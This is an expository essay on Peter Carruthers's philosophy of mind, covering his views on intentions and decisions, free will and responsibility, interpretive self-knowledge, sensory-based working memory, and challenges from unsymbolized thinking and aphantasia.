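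### Intentions and decisions in *Explaining our Actions*

Carruthers returned to intentions in *Explaining our Actions* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), a book on how far common-sense psychology agrees with cognitive science. He thinks common sense is wrong about a great deal but right about intentions. In *Peter Carruthers's "Explaining our Actions"* (2025), a short piece on the book, he agrees with Shepherd that an intention is neither a kind of desire nor a special sort of belief.

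In *The Will*, Carruthers calls intentions "cold", meaning that they involve no feeling. If a student intends to study for a test but would rather play a video game, she feels the desire but not the intention. When she recalls the intention, it directs her attention to things that bear on studying, such as where she left the textbook, and suppresses competing thoughts and movements. Intentions therefore tend to sustain themselves. Carruthers holds that they have no strength of their own, though people differ in willpower, and the same person has less of it after a sleepless night.

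He adds that if the student values being strong-willed, recalling her intention can make her want to carry it out. This is close to the desire that Shepherd thought suspect, but here it supports an intention that already exists. Frankish used it similarly, to explain how people stick to their plans. It doesn't show that people need such a desire in order to form an intention, as the 2007 argument requires.

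Carruthers has moved further from Mele on decisions. In 2010 he still called decisions acts of willing, or events that create new active intentions. In *Mental actions*, he now denies that they are actions of any kind. He describes an experiment in which people watch moving dots and press one key if the dots drift right and another if they drift left. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, one for each key, and the decision is the moment when one group reaches a threshold. That event takes almost no time and nobody controls it, so Carruthers calls it passive, although the competition that leads to it represents the person's reasons.

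If all decisions are like this, Mele's deciders have no act of assent to be aware of. But someone watching dots has an instruction to follow and a fact to get right, while someone choosing between two jobs may spend weeks working out what matters to them. Carruthers would need evidence that such choices also end with a threshold being crossed.

In these summaries he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that no decision is conscious, but he writes of "unconscious decisions" to switch attention when the mind wanders. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, say that such decisions are of the same type as those that follow conscious reasoning, and that both occur in the same brain networks. This fits his earlier view that the reasoning can have conscious steps while the decision itself is unconscious, and the threshold account gives him no reason to abandon that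 view.

### Freedom and responsibility

In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* (2018), Ayan asked Carruthers what his view meant for freedom and responsibility. Carruthers replied that people can still have free will and are not puppets of their unconscious thoughts, because conscious reflection affects what they do. For him, acting freely means acting in accordance with one's own reasons, conscious or not. By this standard, the woman opens the window freely if she does it because she dislikes stuffy air, even though she was never conscious of the decision itself.

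Shepherd notes that theories of free will and autonomy often give a central place to the capacity to decide consciously. If responsibility requires conscious decisions and Carruthers is right that there are none, nobody has ever been responsible for anything, not even a murderer who planned the crime for weeks. This could be a reason to doubt Carruthers or to drop the requirement. King and Carruthers (2012), in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness*, recommend dropping it. They argue that a theory of responsibility should assume as little as possible about how the mind works, so it should not depend on the existence of conscious attitudes.

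Some people keep the requirement because they think that free choices can't be the inevitable result of earlier causes. David Hodgson argued that consciousness might allow choices that physical laws don't determine. King and Carruthers reply that if conscious processes are physical, Hodgson must explain why they alone among brain processes escape determinism, and if they are not physical, how they move the body.

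Robert Kane traces responsibility to choices in which a person is torn, say between taking a job in a new city and staying where she is, and nothing determines which she will choose. Someone could add that people are torn in this way only when they deliberate consciously. King and Carruthers think it implausible to limit responsibility to such choices and what results from them.

Other philosophers think free will requires only awareness of certain features of an action, such as those that matter morally. Caruso, in *Consciousness, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes this view from the view that conscious will must start the action. Carruthers's argument about decisions threatens only the view that requires conscious will. For example, a driver can know that he is endangering a cyclist without being conscious of deciding to overtake.

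Neil Levy, the best-known defender of an awareness requirement, makes a similar point about attitudes. In *A Role for Consciousness After All* (2012), he accepts for the sake of argument that people can't introspect their attitudes. He argues that they still reliably learn what those attitudes are, and that this knowledge changes how they behave. For Levy, it doesn't matter whether they learn this by introspection or by interpreting themselves.

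In later work Levy held that people are responsible only when they are conscious of the morally significant features of what they do. King and Carruthers disagree, though they grant that conscious reflection usually makes people more responsible, because it brings more of their beliefs and values to bear. They blame both a manager who reflects and then rejects a black applicant out of dislike for black people and a manager who hastily rejects one because the applicant "doesn't feel right", but they consider the first manager worse.

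In Levy's example, a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends that evening. Levy would excuse her. King and Carruthers suggest that seeing the date on the calendar may have activated her memory of the anniversary, and that her mind unconsciously judged the anniversary less important than the evening with friends. In that case, her husband could fairly say that she didn't care enough.

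King and Carruthers recognise that the same reasoning could apply to a parent who leaves a child in a hot car on the way to a meeting. If the parent's keys unconsciously reminded them of the child but their attention stayed on the meeting, King and Carruthers say, the parent may have lacked proper concern for the child at that moment. This is hard to accept when the parent is devastated an hour later, and tiredness or habit could have determined what held their attention. King and Carruthers concede that in most real cases nobody could find out which thoughts had been active.

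## From decisions to all thought: the 2017 argument and the challenge of thinking without images

Carruthers soon applied the 2007 argument to judgments, which must settle what someone believes to be true. Peters imagines a person considering the weather who pictures a rainy day and says to herself, "It will rain today." She might say this without believing it, and so leave her umbrella at home. For Carruthers, then, the silent sentence is not a judgment, just as "I'll open the window" is not a decision. Over the next few years he developed two theories, one about how people know their own minds and one about what working memory can hold. In 2017 he argued that no episodic thought is ever conscious.

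### Self-knowledge and working memory

Carruthers set out the ISA theory at length in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He concluded that if people know their attitudes only by turning the mindreading system on themselves, hardly any kinds of attitude are conscious.

Commenting on Carruthers's summary of the theory, the philosopher Fernandez asked how he could know that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, when he has done nothing that anyone could interpret. Carruthers replied that Fernandez searches his memory for facts about Jupiter, not about himself, then says "I believe there are none", aloud or in his head, and learns what he believes by hearing himself say it. Fernandez also knows that he has no opinion on whether the number of stars is even. Carruthers did not address that example, but he could say that Fernandez finds no answer in his memory and hears himself say, "I have no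 idea."

Georges Rey, a colleague of Carruthers at Maryland, thinks sensory evidence is too limited to explain how well people know themselves. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, a jingle and images of Paris going round in his head, and a sudden memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. An interpreter could read these experiences in almost any way, yet Rey would be confident that he was looking forward to Paris, resented the neighbour and wanted the jingle to stop. He suggests that the brain tags its own states, much as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to a file name, and that people confabulate when they fail to attend to the tags.

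Carruthers thinks that images, inner speech and feelings might well be enough evidence in such cases, and Rey fairly asks him to show that they are. But Rey has chosen convenient examples. Carruthers exempts desires and emotions that people feel in response to what is before their minds, and Rey's example of resentment may well be one of these. A better case against Carruthers would be someone who lies still and knows that she has just made a judgment, with no sentence, image or feeling as evidence.

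The other theory concerns working memory, the limited store that keeps a telephone number in mind while someone looks for a pen. In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, a Brains Blog post about his book *The Centered Mind* (2015), Carruthers argues that everything conscious in this store has a sensory component. The mind broadcasts only what attention picks out, and he believes that attention can act only on sensory areas of the brain. An amodal thought, which is not in the format of any sense, therefore can't enter working memory by itself.

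Inner speech does become conscious. To produce it, the mind prepares to speak, holds back the instructions to the muscles and attends to a prediction of how the words would sound. Carruthers, who subtitled his last chapter "The conscious mind as marionette", holds that unconscious decisions determine which sentences people rehearse and what they attend to, even when their thoughts seem to wander against their will.

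In another post on The Brains Blog, Carruthers offers an evolutionary explanation of why people would need sounds and pictures to think about God or arithmetic, when engineers build reasoning systems that need neither. Mammals, and to some extent birds, share a system of attention that evolved to select among things they perceive. Many species also use it to plan, for instance by picturing how dropping stones into a tube would raise the water. When humans began to think about abstract matters, they had to use what they had inherited. Carruthers compares this to having four limbs, since nobody would have grown a third arm even if human life had come to require three hands. The comparison explains why a sensory system would persist if humans have one, but it is not evidence that they have no other way to think.

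### The two arguments of 2017

In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), Carruthers argues that episodic thoughts are unconscious on either of two accounts of consciousness. On one, a mental state is conscious if the mind broadcasts it globally. Judgments and decisions are amodal, and he told Ayan that amodal states never figure in working memory, so the mind never broadcasts them. On the other, a state is conscious if the person is aware of it without interpreting herself, but people know their judgments and decisions only by interpretation.

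In 2011 both arguments relied on the ISA theory. Carruthers reasoned that if the mind broadcast judgments, the mindreading system would receive them, as it receives everything the mind broadcasts, and people would know them directly. Peters replies that the mindreading system may use only some of what the mind broadcasts. Carruthers thinks that the system evolved to interpret behaviour and takes in only what it needs for that, so it might not take in judgments. The theory of working memory gives him a separate reason to deny that the mind broadcasts judgments.

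By 2017, according to Closer to Truth, Carruthers had come to prefer a first-order theory of consciousness. He therefore needs the argument from broadcasting to support his conclusion on his own view, because the argument from immediate access is aimed mainly at people who hold a view he had given up.

Peters also objects that beliefs on any subject can combine in reasoning, which suggests that they enter a common workspace. Carruthers answers that they combine only indirectly, by producing images and silent sentences that enter the workspace in their place. But the mindreading system then has to interpret each sentence, for example as a belief or a supposition, before the rest of the mind can use it properly. If so, people who are poor at mindreading should also have trouble with this kind of reasoning, and Peters argues that studies of autism count against this prediction.

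Carruthers thinks that consciousness includes concepts as well as shapes and sounds. When someone imagines a palm tree on a golden beach, the concepts *palm tree*, *golden* and *beach* are part of what she imagines, just as they would be part of what she saw if she were there. He says that the mind binds the concepts into the image and broadcasts the whole. When Max Beninger, a reader of The Brains Blog, asked how the mind does this, Carruthers replied that he wished he knew, and mentioned the popular idea that the neurons involved fire in time with each other.

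Binding also explains how a silent sentence can be conscious, along with its meaning, while the judgment behind it is not. The woman in the stuffy room hears "It's stuffy in here" as a remark about the air, and may even hear it as her own judgment. Her hearing it that way is conscious, but it is an interpretation of the judgment and comes after it.

But if she can consciously hear a sentence as a remark about the air, she can also consciously see the window as shut, and that looks like a conscious judgment. Carruthers accepted this in 2011 and, as Peters notes, made an exception for "sensorily-embedded judgments", in which a person sees or hears something as a thing of a certain kind. This is one reason he said that "hardly any" kinds of attitude are conscious, whereas the abstract of the 2017 paper describes episodic thoughts as "always unconscious". The two statements are consistent if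 thoughts include only nonsensory attitudes, which is how he used the word with Ayan.

The exception remains under that definition, though it is harder to see. A woman who looks up and sees that the window is shut comes to believe that it is shut. If this counts as judging, some judgments are conscious, and Carruthers's claim applies only to those that go beyond what she perceives, such as the judgment that opening the window would cool the room. He could reply that seeing is not yet judging, because people sometimes distrust their eyes, but then he should not have called these states judgments in 2011.

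### The illusion of immediacy

If people interpret themselves all day long, it is surprising that they don't notice. Carruthers calls their false impression of knowing their thoughts directly "the illusion of immediacy", and he traces it to two rules that he believes the mindreading system follows:

1. If someone thinks that she is in a certain mental state, she is in it.
2. If someone thinks that she is not in a certain mental state, she is not in it.

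The rules make it easier to understand other people. When a man says, "I want to help you", his listener has to work out whether he is sincere and whether he means it literally. Carruthers told Ayan that her task would be impossible if she also had to work out whether he was right about what he wanted. She loses little by assuming that he knows his own mind, because people usually do. But when she applies the same rules to herself, they exclude the possibility that she is wrong about her own mind.

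They also stop her from noticing that she is interpreting. People know that others may lie, so when a remark is ambiguous or the stakes are high, the mindreading system prompts them to stop and think about what the speaker meant. The system doesn't allow for deception in her own words. Carruthers thinks it almost always accepts the first interpretation of them, so their meaning seems obvious to her.

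Someone might object that people believe they know their thoughts directly because they do, just as they believe that water is wet because it is. Carruthers replies that people have evidence only that their reports about themselves are generally reliable. Eyesight is generally reliable too, yet philosophers have often doubted it, and he says that none has ever doubted that people know their own thoughts. The two rules explain well why people once thought such knowledge infallible, but they don't show that it is interpretive, because they would be at least as useful to people who did know their thoughts directly.

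It was also unclear whether everyone has this impression. In the abstract of *Cartesian Epistemology* (2008), Carruthers suggested that the belief that minds are transparent to themselves might be innate. He admitted that nobody had gathered the crucial evidence that people in all cultures hold this belief, and he called on anthropologists to look for it. Three years later he wrote of people having the intuition "across time and place", but the thinkers he named, Aristotle, Augustine, Descartes and Locke, all belong to one tradition. By then he also allowed that people might learn the rules, so his explanation no longer depended on their being innate.

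Carruthers thinks the illusion makes people too sure of their own attitudes. He told Ayan that he sometimes feels irritated and then realises that he is only hungry. Even after years of studying consciousness, he finds it hard to think "I believe I'm angry, but I may not be."

### Is working memory limited to the senses?

Max Beninger, who had asked about binding, went on to attack the theory of working memory in a Duke University dissertation, *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory* (2019). The dissertation disputes the claim that attention reaches only sensory areas. Carruthers supports that claim by saying there is no evidence of attention acting anywhere else. Krempel (2023) points out in *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* that the studies Carruthers relies on gave people things to perceive. It is hardly surprising, then, that their attention acted on sensory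 areas.

Beninger thinks there is evidence of attention outside sensory areas. In 2004 Lau and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they liked and to report either when they felt the intention to press or when they moved. Attending to the intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a non-sensory area in the frontal part of the brain. This seems to support the view that intentions can be conscious, but the participants may have been attending to an image, since merely imagining a movement also activates supplementary motor areas.

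Other experiments suggest that working memory can store information in an amodal form. Nieder (2012) showed monkeys one to four dots or played them one to four tones, and a moment later had them judge whether a new set of dots matched that number. The monkeys were correct about 90% of the time. While they waited, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex each responded to a particular number, whether the monkeys had seen or heard it.

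Lee, Kravitz and Baker (2013) had people remember a picture of an object such as a clock. When the task was to recognise a fragment of that clock, the researchers found information about it in visual areas. When people only had to say whether another object was also a clock, the researchers found the information in the prefrontal cortex and not in visual areas. Carruthers's theory implies a sensory trace in both cases. He could answer that brain scans miss faint traces, or that the prefrontal activity controlled the task and was not what people had in mind. Beninger replies that the prefrontal cortex is a hub of the broadcasting network in the theory of consciousness that Carruthers accepts, so whatever it stores is well placed for broadcast.

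Even if Beninger is right about all this, a monkey that keeps "three" in mind has not made a judgment, and neither has a person who keeps "clock" in mind. The experiments cast doubt on one of Carruthers's reasons for excluding judgments and decisions from working memory, the claim that only sensory contents can enter it, but nobody has yet shown that a judgment can.

### Thinking without words or images

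Some people report thinking without words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives volunteers a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They note what they were experiencing at the moment of the beep, and he interviews them about it later. One volunteer, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure of what she was wondering, but reported no words, no picture of either vehicle and no other symbol. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking.

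Unsymbolized thinking seems to be common. Krempel cites a study by Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) in which 22% of samples included it, compared with 26% for inner speech, and 22 of the 30 volunteers reported it at least once. Carruthers had played down the reports by saying that only some people make them. Krempel answers that one genuine case would refute him.

Carruthers suggests that volunteers had images but forgot them, because they recorded only what they were attending to. This suggestion is awkward for him because he believes that people can introspect their images and inner speech, and a volunteer who says there were no words in her head is reporting on her inner speech. He also relies on Hurlburt's findings about inner speech, and in 2011 he co-wrote a paper, listed on PhilPeople, that defended Hurlburt's method against some of its critics. Hurlburt adds that any bias among his volunteers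 would be towards reporting words, because most people assume they think in words.

Carruthers also suggests that volunteers work out what they must have been thinking. When the beep went off, a woman named Diane was standing in front of some breakfast cereal and wondering whether to buy it, as any onlooker might have guessed. Krempel looked up the full report and found more than an onlooker would have guessed. Diane was also considering that she rarely ate breakfast, that the cereal might go to waste, and what it would cost, and she was thinking that she disliked buying groceries because it involved too many decisions.

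Carruthers supposes that Abigail silently asked herself about the car and the truck just before the beep. On his account, her mindreading system concluded that she was wondering about them, and this belief remained when the beep sounded, though the words had gone. Krempel objects that the belief would then be a conscious thought without images, since Abigail could report and remember it. But Carruthers's reply to Fernandez also works here. People can put a stored belief into words even if it wasn't conscious beforehand, so Abigail's report does not show that her mind was broadcasting anything amodal when the beep sounded.

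This is his best answer, and it is consistent with everything the volunteers said except that they were experiencing the thought, which he has to treat as the illusion of immediacy. But he has no evidence of the earlier sentence. Hurlburt asks only about the moment of the beep, so we can't tell from his records whether there was one.

### Aphantasia

Carruthers could still say that people who report unsymbolized thoughts use images the rest of the time. But some people say they never use images. People with aphantasia can't form mental images, or form only very weak ones. By one estimate that Krempel cites, about 3.9% of people have weak or absent visual imagery and 0.8% have none. In another study, 34% of people with aphantasia reported no imagery for any of the senses. If they are right, they can't hear an inner voice either.

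Lennon argues in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?* that some people with aphantasia have thoughts that involve no imagery and yet feel like something to have. His evidence for the feeling comes largely from an online forum, where one person wrote, "I FEEL my thought, in a more abstract way." If Lennon is right, Carruthers loses his reply to first-order theorists, which assumes that thoughts have no feel of their own. Forum posts are weak evidence against that assumption, because a person under the illusion of immediacy would probably write the same thing.

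Krempel's argument relies on evidence about people who lack mental imagery, not on how thoughts feel. Carruthers holds that people reason reflectively using conscious images and inner speech, so someone with neither should be unable to reason this way. Yet people with aphantasia live ordinary lives, do well on IQ tests and often discover only as adults that other people really do see mental images. Researchers usually select them by asking about visual imagery, however, so many of them may still have inner speech. The argument depends most on people with no imagery of any kind, and psychologists have barely studied their reasoning separately.

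A reader of The Brains Blog told Carruthers that he could imagine the dragon Smaug without seeing anything. Carruthers answered that introspection should not be trusted. He guessed that the reader had a vague, barely dragon-like image, with the concept of Smaug bound into it, and overlooked it because it seemed irrelevant. He also thought that someone with no imagery of touch should be unable to compare two strokes on the arm a few seconds apart. The reader replied that he could tell which stroke was longer, but seemed to do so by measuring each as it happened and comparing the measurements.

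Experiments support the reader, at least for vision. If people imagine a red pattern and are then shown a red pattern in one eye and a green one in the other, they tend to see the red one. Keogh and Pearson found no such effect in people with aphantasia. Wicken and colleagues found that frightening pictures produced similar bodily signs of fear in people with and without aphantasia, but frightening stories produced much weaker signs in people with aphantasia. Nobody had asked the participants to imagine anything, so those with aphantasia can't have been refusing to try.

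Some philosophers, including Bence Nanay, suggest that people with aphantasia have visual images but are not conscious of them. This would explain why these people do well on tasks that seem to need imagery. Krempel points out that it wouldn't help Carruthers, who says that *conscious* thinking needs images. If the mind broadcasts the unnoticed images, Carruthers would also have to either say that these people are wrong about their whole mental lives or give up the idea that whatever the mind broadcasts is conscious.

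Spatial imagery would suit Carruthers better. Beninger describes a person with aphantasia who saw a shape and, four seconds later, had to say whether a dot fell inside or outside it. This person was right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for other people. The researchers suggested that the person had stored the shape as a set of spatial relations. Beninger counts that as non-sensory, but Carruthers includes spatial layout among the things that visual areas process, so he could call it a sensory representation even though it involves no picture. It is harder to see how a spatial layout could express the thought that a friend was being sarcastic.

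For thoughts like that, most people would use inner speech. Nicholas Watkins, who has aphantasia, reports "unheard" words that carry his thoughts. Krempel suggests that his mind may select the words and even specify their sounds, but stop before producing anything like hearing them. If so, language can carry conscious thoughts without a sensory component, and Carruthers's theory of working memory is wrong. If Watkins has a trace of sound or of mouth movements that he doesn't notice, his case doesn't refute the theory. Researchers have tested for aphantasia mainly with pictures, so for now the evidence about unheard words comes from people's own reports.
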